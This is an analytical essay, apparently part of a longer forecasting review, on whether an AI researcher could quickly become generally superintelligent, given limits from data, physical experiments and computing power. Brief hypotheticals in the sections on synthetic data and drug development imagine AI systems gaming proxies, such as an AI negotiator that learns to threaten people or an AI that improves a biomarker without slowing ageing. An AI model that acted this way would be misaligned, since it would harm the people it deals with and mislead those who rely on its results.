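If skill at AI research doesn't carry over directly to other fields, a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) has to train AI systems for each of them, including medicine and management. Training requires information about which attempts succeed. One objection to a short last step is that AI research produces plenty of this information about AI but none about patients, employees or foreign governments.

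The objection concerns skills that human experts already have, such as choosing a treatment or negotiating a treaty. How quickly an AI could then make new discoveries is a separate question.

### The training loop

In training by trial and error, the AI repeatedly attempts a task, each attempt is scored, and the training software adjusts the AI to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A SIAR could run more attempts and make better adjustments. But the AI learns little from a score that is a poor indicator of whether the attempt worked.

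In coding and much of AI research, a computer can score the work. If the task is to make a program run faster, the computer can time the new version within minutes. A doctor may wait years to learn whether a treatment prevented a relapse, and the patient might have stayed healthy without it. Whether a treaty succeeded is partly a matter of opinion, and historians may still disagree decades later.

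Luck makes scores less informative. Suppose that better management raises a project's chance of success from 50% to 55%. An 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual standard of statistical significance would require about 1,600 projects under each style of management. Running many projects at once would provide enough results, but if each project takes a year, the AI still has to wait a year in each round before it can learn from them.

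Chan and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that a shortage of data could hold back AI progress, but that the constraint "varies substantially across domains". Companies used to rely mainly on text from the internet, and the supply of new text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress past 2028. That makes scored attempts more important, even in fields where they are slow or expensive.

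The forecasts don't account for these differences between fields. AI 2027 applies one progress multiplier to all the work between a SIAR and general superintelligence (ASI). The December 2025 model leaves out data bottlenecks, as Lifland acknowledged. It implicitly assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms, although data could be more or less of a constraint than that. Lifland guessed that including data would lengthen his timelines a bit, at least if AI companies can't fully rely on synthetic data. This was one of his main reasons for moving his median date for automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032. He didn't give it as a main reason for adjusting his takeoff forecast, even though data from other fields matters more there.

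### Where the score comes from

The table sorts tasks by the source of their feedback, roughly from the easiest to the hardest for a SIAR to provide.

| Source of the score | Example | What a SIAR could build | What it could not supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof or code | Proving a theorem | Endless practice problems and a program that checks each step | A score for which theorems are worth proving |
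| Simulation | Designing a turbine blade | A faster simulator and millions of trial designs | Certainty that real air behaves like the simulated air |
| Laboratory | Planning how to make a new chemical | Software that picks the most informative reactions to run | The results of reactions nobody has run |
| Human response | Negotiating a contract | Simulated negotiators based on transcripts | Real people's reactions to tactics nobody has tried |
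| Events years later | Advising a government on sanctions | Practice on past cases with the outcome hidden | The outcomes of policies no government chose |

Most professions include tasks from several rows. A radiologist who suspects a tumour may learn from a biopsy within days whether she was right, while a colleague who treats the tumour waits years to learn the outcome. An AI could therefore become superhuman at part of a doctor's job well before the rest.

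*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of systems that automate scientific research, ranks the sciences in a similar order. Computational and formal sciences rank highest, followed by physics, chemistry and parts of biology, and then by medicine, the social sciences and Earth science. The survey's scale runs from level 0, where people do everything, to level 4, where AI completes ordinary research without them. At level 2, AI does much of the work but people check the results. No field convincingly reaches level 3, where AI leads the research and no longer needs routine checking.

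The survey attributes the lead of the computational sciences to the material they work with, and warns against treating that lead as evidence of general scientific ability. A machine can run, repeat and check code or a proof. In robotics, a method that works in simulation may fail on real sensors and motors. In chemistry, a plan that looks sound on a computer may not work with a laboratory's instruments. Climate scientists have huge archives of satellite data, but they can't rerun the Earth with a different atmosphere.

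This ranking shows where today's systems struggle, which may differ from where a superintelligent AI researcher would. A system can also have the skills of a good doctor without being able to conduct medical research on its own.

Feedback in AI research is also less perfect than the objection suggests. *AutoResearch AI* notes that running code can show whether a measurement improved, but not whether the result is important. According to Chan and colleagues, large training runs can take three months or more. To become far better than humans at choosing research directions, a SIAR must have learned from some feedback that was slow, expensive or a matter of judgement, which is a reason to expect it to cope with other fields. But AI researchers can use small experiments to help predict the result of a large one, and a diplomat has no equally easy way to test a treaty.

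### AlphaZero and AlphaFold

Two DeepMind systems illustrate how much the source of feedback matters. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, without studying human games. The rules determined who had won. About 5,000 specialised chips generated the games. AlphaZero then beat a champion program in each of the three.

AlphaZero played 21 million games in training. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) calculated that a professional playing five games a day would need 11,500 years to play that many. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that one design was enough for chess, shogi and Go, although people had never found successful rules of thumb for Go, and shogi has about 10²⁴ times as many possible positions as chess. AlphaZero also learned to judge positions well. It defeated the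 chess program Stockfish while searching 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein from its sequence of building blocks. It learned from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive of structures that laboratories had measured over decades. It couldn't generate its own training data from scratch, because no simple rule shows whether a predicted structure is right. *Deep Learning-Based Advances in Protein Structure Prediction* reports that the first version trained on 29,427 proteins and that its developers tested it on another 1,820. According to *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era*, better experimental techniques made the PDB's growth possible, and that growth enabled this kind of prediction.

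The rules of Go determine which moves are good, so a computer can find good moves by working out the consequences of the rules. The laws of physics also determine how a protein folds, but calculating the fold from those laws alone was impractical, and laboratory measurements provided a shortcut. A superintelligent AI researcher might make more such calculations practical by writing faster and more accurate simulators. Some tasks that now depend on laboratory measurements would then rely more on computation, as Go does.

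Diplomacy is harder to change in this way. Whether a foreign minister will accept a proposed border depends on her beliefs, her rivals and the promises she has made in private. An AI that doesn't have this information can't calculate her answer, however good its software is.

### Synthetic data

Even AlphaFold didn't rely entirely on measurements. Its second version also used synthetic data, meaning training examples that an AI generates. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* describes the procedure:

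1. Train a network on measured structures from the PDB.
2. Use it to predict the structures of about 350,000 other proteins.
3. Keep only the predictions in which the network has high confidence.
4. Train a new network on a mixture of measured and predicted structures.

The predictions made up 75% of AlphaFold's final training set, according to *AlphaFold2 in biomedical research*. The model was already highly accurate without them, but they improved it considerably.

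The new network could learn from the earlier network's answers because the developers made the task harder the second time. They hid some of the information, such as part of the protein or some of the related sequences, so the new network had to learn to reach the same answer with less information.

The method works only if most of the answers are right. *NeoaPred*, a system that helps predict which fragments of tumour proteins will provoke an immune response, used it on a smaller scale. It predicted 48,930 structures and discarded the 84% whose confidence scores were too low. Confidence was a useful filter because it correlated with accuracy (a correlation of up to 0.72), and measuring that correlation required comparing predictions with real structures.

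Good synthetic data can also help neighbouring fields. The AlphaFold database offers over 200 million predicted structures, according to *AI-Driven Deep Learning Techniques in Protein Structure Prediction*. *Predicting Structural Susceptibility of Proteins to Proteolytic Processing* reports that adding some of them to the training data improved a model that predicts where enzymes cut proteins. A SIAR may therefore not need new measurements for every task in biology if it has good ones for a closely related task.

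A SIAR could generate millions of simulated negotiations to train an AI negotiator, but it would have trouble telling which were realistic. Transcripts of real negotiations show the deal both sides signed, but seldom the worst deal each would have accepted. If the simulated negotiators gave in too easily to threats, the AI negotiator would learn to threaten people. As with the simulated jurors, the SIAR would have to keep checking the simulated negotiators against real people.

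Synthetic data therefore works best where a SIAR can check it against rules or measurements. In fields that depend on human responses, it reduces the number of real examples an AI needs, but nobody knows by how much.

### Learning from fewer examples

A SIAR could also look for ways to learn more from each example, which humans show is possible. A professional who plays five games a day for 20 years plays about 36,500 games, less than a five-hundredth of AlphaZero's total. This comparison exaggerates the difference in learning efficiency because AlphaZero ended up far stronger than any human, but people clearly become very good with much less practice.

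EfficientZero, built by Ye and colleagues, is evidence that better algorithms can narrow this difference. It learned 26 Atari video games with only two hours of play per game. Its median score was 109%, on a scale where random play counts as 0% and a human tester who had also practised for about two hours counts as 100%. DeepMind's earlier system, DQN, had a median of 96% after 500 times as much play.

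Most of the gain came from software. EfficientZero is based on DeepMind's MuZero, which had a median of only 23% after the same two hours. The most important change was training the system to predict the game's next state, which let it learn from every moment of play, even when the score stayed the same. Without this change, EfficientZero's median fell to 34%. A SIAR should be very good at finding such improvements, because it can test them entirely on a computer.

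The results for individual games were much less even.

| Game | Random play | Human | EfficientZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 414.1 |
| Road Runner | 11.5 | 7,845 | 17,751 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,100 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 97 |

EfficientZero beat the human in 14 of the 26 games. Its mean score of 194% makes it look better than that, but *Breakout* alone contributes 55 percentage points. Learning more from each score doesn't help much if the AI almost never scores. In *Private Eye*, a detective game where points are rare, EfficientZero did barely better than random play.

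The human tester already knew what a car or a submarine was before the first game, while EfficientZero had to learn everything from the screen. A SIAR would start with broad knowledge from text, so it might also need much less practice. But two hours of Atari include 100,000 chances to act, and a game can start again after every mistake. A diplomat may take part in only a few dozen important negotiations in a career. EfficientZero makes large gains in data efficiency more plausible, but it doesn't show that an AI could become an expert from a few dozen examples.

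### Unused information in existing records

Existing archives may already contain much of the data a SIAR needs. AlphaFold supports this idea as well as the objection. Many researchers had access to the PDB, and better software found patterns in it that they had missed. A SIAR might find such patterns in court files, company emails or hospital records.

Few fields have an archive as good as the PDB. *Airalogy* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that only about 8% of research papers use AI methods, and attributes this to a lack of high-quality data. AI-driven research is concentrated in fields with large public datasets, such as protein structures, chemical compounds and medical images. Yang and colleagues developed a platform for recording laboratory data, so they have an interest in emphasising this problem, but their examples show how it arises.

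In one example, several researchers test whether a drug slows the growth of cancer cells. One records the cells, drug, concentration and result. Another writes only "C: HeLa, D: Compound A, I: 45". HeLa is a common line of human cancer cells, but "I" could stand for inhibition or the initial number of cells. A SIAR could probably work out the meaning from the researcher's other notes. However, the entry doesn't give the drug's concentration, and if nobody wrote it down anywhere, no amount of intelligence can reliably recover it.

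Complete records can also be misleading. If doctors give a strong drug mostly to their sickest patients, patients who take it may die more often than those who don't, and an AI that learned only from the outcomes would conclude that the drug is dangerous. It could correct for this if the records showed how ill each patient had been. If doctors didn't record this, the AI would need other evidence, such as an earlier trial that assigned the drug at random.

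Existing records are most useful in fields where people record both their decisions and their reasons. Appeal courts, for example, publish long explanations of their rulings. But managers rarely explain in writing why they promoted one employee instead of another, and they never find out how the other would have done in the job.

### Experience from deployed copies

An AI company could collect new data by deploying its systems. Kokotajlo has suggested that an AI needing more examples than a human to learn something might make up for this by learning from all its deployed copies. He was discussing the automation of AI research, but the same could be true in other fields.

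Suppose a million copies each negotiate one contract a day. A human who negotiates 250 contracts a year for 30 years completes 7,500, so the copies would gain more experience in a day than 130 people do in their whole careers. The company could use all of it to train the next version. The copies could also detect very small effects. The comparison of management styles, which needs about 3,200 projects, would take up less than 1% of them.

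However many copies were running, though, some events, such as wars and financial crises, would remain as rare as before. The copies also need to try different things. If they all open negotiations in the same way, the company learns nothing about other openings. To learn about those, it would have to let some copies use tactics that it expects to be worse for its customers. Many customers would also refuse to share confidential negotiations or medical records.

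Data from other fields may also arrive too late. In AI 2027, OpenBrain first uses Agent-5 only inside the company, where it can learn office politics but not medicine. If OpenBrain waited until it had a SIAR to start collecting data from hospitals and law firms, it would have only about two months before the forecast's median date for ASI. That is long enough to collect useful data on negotiations that last a week, but not on treatments that take a year to work. A company that had already sold AI systems to these customers for years could have most of the data when the last step began. Widespread use of AI before the takeoff would therefore make a short last step more likely.

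### Human experts also have limited data

The definition of ASI compares an AI with human experts, who also had to learn from late and noisy feedback. If a diplomat can master the job after 50 important negotiations, the job can't require data from 50,000. An AI could also combine the experience of many people. If 500 diplomats each left records of 50 negotiations, an AI could study all 25,000, while each diplomat would mostly remember their own.

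The doubled-gap rule sometimes makes the standard easier to meet in fields with poor feedback. If diplomats learn little from experience, the best diplomats may be only slightly better than the median, and an ASI might meet the standard just by being well informed and avoiding careless mistakes.

But the best diplomats may be much better than the median because they have learned from things that nobody records, such as a minister's tone of voice or a remark over dinner. An ASI would then have to greatly outperform them without some of the experience that made them good. The records of 500 diplomats might not help much if all 500 left out the same important details.

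The comparison with humans is therefore a good answer to the claim that superhuman skill always requires far more data than any expert has had. But it doesn't show that an AI could learn the same skill from the available records of experts' experience. Whether it could depends on how much those records leave out and how far a SIAR can improve data efficiency.

The definition also affects how much a few difficult fields matter. Under the April 2025 definition, one field with too little data could hold up the last step, but an AI can fail at 5% of remote jobs and still pass the December 2025 test. Diplomats and sanctions advisers are rare enough to fall within that 5%. Programmers and accountants are far more common, but they work with plenty of records and get frequent feedback. Management would be a more serious obstacle, because managers make up a large share of the people who can work remotely.

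## Whether experiments in the physical world set the pace

Some of what an AI might need to know isn't recorded anywhere, because nobody has done the experiments yet. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) could plan an experiment in seconds, but cells would still grow and patients recover at their usual speeds. If general superintelligence (ASI) depended on the results, the last step would take at least as long as the experiments.

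### Limits on the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a well-known version of this objection in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He treats intelligence as economists treat labour or capital. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots, and a very intelligent AI may likewise gain little from more intelligence if something else limits it. He lists five such limits and expects AI to find ways around some of them in time.

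| Limit | Example | How AI might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cell cultures take days or weeks to grow | New methods that replace animal experiments with work on cells |
| Need for data | Particle physicists lack the measurements to choose between theories | Building a bigger accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Three bodies orbiting one another move chaotically | Only slightly better predictions |
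| Constraints from humans | The law requires clinical trials | A better trial system, or science that makes trials cheaper |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

Amodei still expects a great deal from AI in biology. He guesses that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. One such tool is CRISPR. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system it comes from, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He infers that smarter researchers would make such discoveries much sooner. The example somewhat overstates how much intelligence alone would help, since biologists spent part of those 25 years on experiments that showed how the bacterial system works.

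He estimates that AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as fast, achieving 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He is even open to 1,000 years of progress in that time, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. These views are consistent because independent experiments can run at the same time, while experiments that build on one another must run in sequence. A laboratory with a million benches could finish a million independent two-week experiments in two weeks, but it would need 20 weeks for ten that each depend on the one before.

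A tenfold speedup is far below the almost 600-fold average that the forecast assumes for the last step. But Amodei's estimate starts from an AI that is already smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer. That is close to a top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), so his 5 to 10 years mostly cover the period after an AI has mastered the other fields, not the time it takes to master them.

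Amodei expects such an AI to build better ones, but he thinks the effect will be smaller than people imagine because the same limits will hold back the smarter systems too. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objected that nobody can be confident that these bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. That objection is reasonable over ten years but much weaker over two months, because the ways around a bottleneck often have to be built first, as with the bigger accelerator.

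### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the outside world to slow AI down much more. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation of their work, Narayanan divides the path from a new AI method to its wider effects into four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. Early adopters try the products, and finally people and organisations adapt to them. According to the pair's newsletter of the same name, benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and this would still be true if AI learned to improve itself.

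Someone who holds this view could accept a last step of two months and still expect the world to change gradually. But Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the outside world limits how fast an AI can learn. Their main example is the self-driving car. Better cars could drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which led to better cars. AlphaZero went through a similar loop in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades because safety limited how much each round of driving could expand on the last. An AI would probably have to experiment on people to learn new things about medicines or economic policy, and societies shouldn't let such experiments multiply quickly.

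AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes these passages and answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after 10 or 20 hours. On this view, testing took decades because current AI learns inefficiently from data, and there is no obvious reason why future AI should learn less efficiently than people.

The reply works fairly well for driving, although a teenager learning to drive has already spent years watching traffic. It works less well for drug testing, because nobody has yet observed whether a new drug damages the human liver. A more efficient learner could recognise the damage after fewer patients, but some people would still have to take the drug first unless the learner could simulate the body accurately.

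Learning a skill can also be much quicker than proving it. Roughly one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are at least as safe, a company would have to drive them about 300 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each drove 100 miles a day would need only a month, but few cities would allow 100,000 cars that nobody had shown to be safe. The slow step in this case is getting permission, which a superintelligent AI might be good at.

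In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, asked Narayanan what would happen if an AI could train on games, code and simulations and then handle messier tasks with little practice. Narayanan agreed that this, or a convincing simulation of the real world, would be strong evidence against a speed limit. So would an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell. He added that the consequences of errors also explain much about where AI agents do and don't work well, since a mistake in a research summary usually does less harm than a mistake in spending a customer's money.

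### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the total benefit of speeding up only part of a job:

time = T × (p + (1 − p) / s)

T is the original length of the job, p is the share of it that nothing can speed up, and s is the speedup of everything else. However large s becomes, the job takes at least p × T. If a researcher spends one day in ten waiting for cells to grow, even infinitely fast thinking would make the research at most ten times as fast.

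The forecast's median time for the last step is 95 years if only humans do the work, and 0.16 calendar years with AI speeding it up. Kokotajlo and Lifland do not apply Amdahl's law to these figures. The table shows the result of applying it if some share of the 95 years has to pass in real time and AI speeds up the rest as forecast.

| Share that passes in real time | Years of real-time waiting | Length of the last step |
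|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.16 years |
| 0.1% | 0.095 | 0.25 years |
| 1% | 0.95 | 1.1 years |
| 10% | 9.5 | 9.6 years |

Even 0.17% of the work, or two months of waiting, would double the length of the step if the AI couldn't speed it up. Once an AI does most of the work hundreds of times faster than people, the part it can't speed up takes nearly all the time.

The table shows how sensitive the forecast is, but not which row is right. The 95 years measure research on AI software, and nobody has estimated how much waiting for physical experiments in other fields would add. The percentages also treat all waiting as consecutive, but a thousand one-year trials take only one year if they run at the same time. The delay depends on the longest chain of experiments in which each needs the result of the one before, so the question is whether ASI requires any chain that lasts more than a few weeks.

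### Choosing better experiments

Kokotajlo and Lifland discuss Amdahl's law as an objection to their progress multipliers for AI research. They reply that the law assumes a fixed amount of work, whereas a better researcher can reach the same result with less. Suppose researchers spend half their time running experiments, and an AI can't run them any faster. According to Amdahl's law, research could at most double in speed. But if the AI chose experiments that were each five times as valuable, research would progress five times as fast even though every experiment took as long as before.

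They think there is a lot of room for such improvement, and that an AI at the limits of intelligence could be at least 1,000 times better than people at choosing experiments. Even a tenfold reduction in the number of consecutive experiments would cut the 9.5 years of waiting in the last row of the table to 0.95, and the whole step to about 1.1 years.

The reply is weaker outside AI research. A SIAR is by definition superb at choosing experiments on AI, but the ability to choose experiments well in biology is one of the things the last step has to produce. Even with perfect judgement, a project that needs new physical evidence has to run at least one experiment, and if that experiment takes a year, the project will take at least a year.

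AI research also has slow processes, such as training runs that last longer than the forecast's median for the whole last step. Chan and colleagues suggest that a company could get around these by continuing to improve the same model after its main training run, or by using more efficient methods that reach the same level with less training. They consider it unclear how much either would help. Biologists have fewer such options, because better software can't speed up biological processes such as aging in mice.

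### How long a new drug would take

Drug development shows how much time can be saved by choosing experiments better. Amodei writes that experiments can take days or weeks on cells and months or more on animals, and often take years on people. The table uses durations in these ranges for an imaginary drug. In the middle column, the AI chooses so well that one experiment of each kind is enough. In the last column, the drug is also so effective that the trial and its approval take nine months, as long as the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 took to win approval.

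| Stage | Typical project | One experiment of each kind | Very effective drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 10 rounds of 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Animals | 4 rounds of 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| People | 3 trials of 2 years | 2 years | 9 months |
| Total | 7.4 years | 2.3 years | 1 year |

Better choices reduce the number of consecutive experiments from 17 to 3, but the project becomes only about three times as fast. This is because most of the eliminated experiments are short ones on cells, and the slowest experiment, the human trial, is still needed.

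The quality of a drug also affects how long its trials take because, as Amodei explains, much of the slowness of trials comes from testing drugs that barely work. Suppose half of all patients recover without treatment. If a drug raises this to 55%, a trial needs about 1,600 patients in each group. If it raises recovery to 90%, about 20 in each group are enough, and a hospital might find those 40 patients in a week. An AI that designs better drugs would therefore also shorten the trials, except where the effect is slow to appear. A drug that is supposed to prevent relapses for two years needs a two-year trial even if it works perfectly.

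Treatments for ageing are an extreme case, since their full effects take decades to appear. Amodei hopes for a biological marker that would quickly show whether a treatment slows ageing. The marker would have to be very reliable, or an AI might find drugs that improve it without slowing ageing, much as an AI lawyer might learn to persuade only simulated jurors.

He also thinks regulators could arguably have approved the COVID-19 vaccines in about two months. With that figure in the last column, the imaginary project would still take five and a half months, almost three times the median length of the last step. If ASI had to bring a new drug to patients, a last step of two months would be practically impossible.

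**Automated laboratories.** Amodei pictures AI as a biologist who invents methods and directs experiments, either by controlling laboratory robots or by telling people what to do. Robots would save some time on each experiment. If a two-week cell experiment takes 3 days of handling and 11 days of growth, infinitely fast robots would cut it to 11 days. Robots would help more by running thousands of experiments at once, day and night, so an AI could test many ideas in each round.

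Slow cells aren't the only obstacle at present. *AutoResearch AI* finds that current systems have made the most progress in searching the literature, drafting and coding. They are much worse at checking their own results, abandoning weak ideas and dealing with unexpected problems. A biologist who notices on the second day that a culture looks contaminated can throw it away. An automated system that misses this may collect useless measurements for two weeks and then plan the next round around them. A SIAR would presumably be better at avoiding this, since AI research also requires noticing failed experiments early.

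### Learning biology without waiting for discoveries

Since the definitions of ASI require skill rather than discoveries, an ASI must be able to plan a cancer trial far better than any oncologist, but it can qualify as an ASI before the trial finishes. This greatly weakens the objection to a short last step. Work in accounting, programming or law may not require physical experiments at all.

The objection partly holds in the laboratory sciences, because an AI may need to see how its own experiments turn out before it can choose them much better than any human. In 58 days, it could complete four consecutive rounds of two-week cell experiments. A biologist who starts a new round every two weeks for 30 years completes about 780. The AI could run thousands of experiments in each round, and it could also practise on published experiments whose results it hadn't seen. But scientists chose those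 published experiments to answer their own questions, so they may be enough to train an AI to the level of the best biologists without teaching it to choose experiments that no biologist would think of. If learning to do that took 50 rounds instead of four, the AI would need almost two years.

Under the April 2025 definition of ASI, one science with slow experiments could delay the whole last step. It probably wouldn't delay passing the December test, since few remote workers design laboratory experiments.

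The objection applies much more strongly to actual discoveries. An ASI could prove new theorems without waiting for anything outside its computers, and it might find patterns in old measurements that everyone had missed. But a new material or medicine has to be made and tested. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI that is superhuman in general might not speed up technology much, because experiments take time, specialised materials need new supply chains and companies have to comply with regulations. They also think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades.

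Amodei's estimate for biology lies between these outcomes. A tenfold speedup would be enormous by historical standards, but cures would still come years after the first superhuman biologist.

### Robots and factories after ASI

In AI 2027, the physical world also changes more slowly than the AI does. Agent-5 is a general superintelligence by December 2027. In 2028, new medicines arrive every week but move through the FDA at an unprecedented yet still "excruciatingly slow" pace. Cures for most diseases exist by 2029.

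Factories also take time to build. During 2028, the United States and China set up special economic zones where they waive most regulations and let AI plan production. Human workers build the factories while Agent-5 instructs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Existing factories switch to making robots, much as car factories switched to making tanks and planes in the Second World War. The robots help build better factories, which make better robots. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month.

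If this economy had to support itself, it would double in size in about a year. Trade with the rest of the world makes it grow faster. The scenario compares the one-year doubling time with the present human economy, which doubles about every 20 years, and with a car factory, which produces roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. Plants and insects can double in weeks, so robots might eventually do so too, but they would first have to become far more sophisticated.

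At a constant rate of a million robots a month, the zones would need 14 years to build one for each of the United States' roughly 170 million workers. If production doubled every year, they would need about three and a half years. So even on assumptions very favourable to rapid change, AI would take years to replace human physical labour, compared with weeks for the last step.

Narayanan expects a longer delay. In his conversation with Cotra, he predicted that AI would transform the economy gradually over decades, whatever happened inside AI companies. He and Kapoor point to a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like this make hospitals cautious about new systems.

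The AI Futures Project answers that the most eager users set the pace. In one study it cites, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without any formal decision by their hospitals. The project expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to matter most, but concedes that industry faces higher barriers because robots must be built and factories refitted. A superintelligence could help by persuading officials to remove regulations, but that would not shorten physical delays such as the time a concrete floor needs to set.

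These delays don't protect people equally from every use of AI. In their conversation, Cotra and Narayanan disagree about which moment matters. Narayanan means the point when companies run entirely on AI, which the most cautious industries will postpone. Cotra worries about the first use with catastrophic effects, which may come much earlier because regulations and customers' preferences do little to restrain people who intend harm. In an example from Chan and colleagues, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient.

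## Whether better software can reach general superintelligence without more computing power

Chips take months to make, and chip factories take years to build. Kokotajlo and Lifland keep these delays out of their forecast by assuming that a company trains every system, from the superhuman coder to general superintelligence (ASI), with the same amount of computing power. All the improvement then has to come from better software, and they concede that these gains might slow dramatically before ASI.

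### Why fixed computing power matters most at the end

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the last step has to rely on harder ones. Some of these may work only with more chips than the company has. Chan and colleagues point out that the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, improves large training runs a lot but small ones relatively little. A company that never increased the size of its training runs might miss the next idea of this kind.

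Each new field may also need its own training, which could take a lot of computing power. Suppose that a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) took three months to train, and that 50 other fields each need a tenth as much computing power. Training for all 50 would take 15 months on the same chips. To finish in the forecast's 58 days, the SIAR would have to make training about eight times as efficient.

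Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for this problem in an earlier step. They gave a 30% chance that turning a superhuman coder into a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would take much more computing power, because the AI might have to practise on research projects that last years of subjective time. They made no separate allowance for law, biology or politics.

An eightfold saving in computing power is small if software is still improving quickly. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. At that rate, human researchers would need just over a year for the three doublings that make an eightfold saving. At 250 times that pace, a SIAR would need less than two days. The computing power needed for extra training therefore matters mainly if software progress has slowed by then.

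### How r determines whether progress speeds up

Forecasters describe diminishing returns with a number called r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much AI research, for instance by running twice as many equally good AI researchers.

Suppose AI does all the research, and the first doubling of the research total takes eight months. The second doubling requires twice as much work, but the AI workforce has grown by then.

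| r | Growth in the workforce per doubling of the research total | Second doubling takes | Third doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 4 months | 2 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 8 months | 8 months |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 11 months | 16 months |

Progress speeds up above 1, because the workforce grows faster than the work gets harder, and fades below 1. The table assumes that twice as many AI researchers get twice as much done, which is optimistic.

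### Estimates of r

AI 2027's median case implies an r of about 4. Tom Davidson's best guess in 2022 was 2, and in 2025 he and Houlden lowered it to 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used historical data on three areas of AI research to obtain central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, which Chan and colleagues cite. The 90% intervals for two of the areas include values below 1. Ho and Whitfill have warned in a newsletter for Epoch AI that the data behind the debate are less reliable than most people realise.

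Davidson and Houlden started with a measurement from computer vision and adjusted it five times.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (the original measurement) | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Techniques applied after the main training run help too | 4 |
| The supply of chips for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer look for ideas that work only at larger scales | 1.7 |
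| Software is closer to its limits by the time AI does all the research | 1.2 |

The estimate of r falls from 4 to 1.7 because computing power is held fixed. If the company's stock of chips kept growing, r would be much further above 1.

Kokotajlo and Lifland think Davidson gives too little credit to new capabilities. He mainly measures how much less computing power a new algorithm needs to match an old system. They would also ask how much more computing power the old algorithm would need to match the new system, which might be an impossible amount. They compare this to chess, where Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years and still lose to the best programs. This is a good reason to think r is higher than estimates based on efficiency data, but it doesn't show how much higher.

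AI 2027's forecast for the last step depends heavily on the answer. If r were 2 instead of 4 and each gap still multiplied the speed of research by 5, its formula would give about 1,100 human-only years for the last step instead of about 80. With the forecast's progress multipliers, that much work would take almost two years. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for the years between a median researcher and a SAR corresponds to values of r from about 1.3 to 17, so it narrowly excludes Davidson and Houlden's median.

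Forecasters who agree on r can still disagree about how quickly progress would accelerate. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at Ho and Whitfill's average and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Their calculation uses Ho and Whitfill's estimate that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Most economic models assume that doubling makes progress at most twice as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work. With the same r but Davidson and Houlden's more pessimistic assumption about duplication, the tenfold acceleration would take about three years.

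### How far a software-driven acceleration would go

An r above 1 today wouldn't guarantee ASI, because r must fall as software approaches the limit of what any program could do with the available chips. Davidson and Houlden guess that this limit is 6 to 16 factors of ten beyond the first AI that can do all AI research. Training such an AI might take 10²⁸ operations, while a person learns everything they know with about 10²⁴. Software could therefore improve about 10,000-fold just by matching the efficiency of human learning. It could surpass that efficiency because people see little data for the size of their brains, spend much of their lives on irrelevant activities and can't copy what colleagues have learned. These gains would be far larger than any on record; the largest that Davidson and Houlden cite is a hundredfold gain in training efficiency over three years.

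In their model, software progress initially becomes 8 times as fast when AI takes over the research, with a range from 2 to 32. They then estimate how many years' worth of progress software alone would deliver. One year's worth is the recent annual gain from chips and software combined, roughly a tenfold increase in effective compute.

| Progress from software alone | Chance of achieving it within a year | Chance of achieving it within four months |
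|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

To relate this to superintelligence, Davidson and Houlden use a conversion by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Six years' worth of progress, or a million-fold increase in effective compute, might give a company 1,000 times as many AI researchers. Each would think four times as fast and be about three gaps above the top human expert. ASI requires a lead of two gaps, so six years' worth of progress would provide more than enough depth. They give no probability for six years, but it must be between 20% and 60%.

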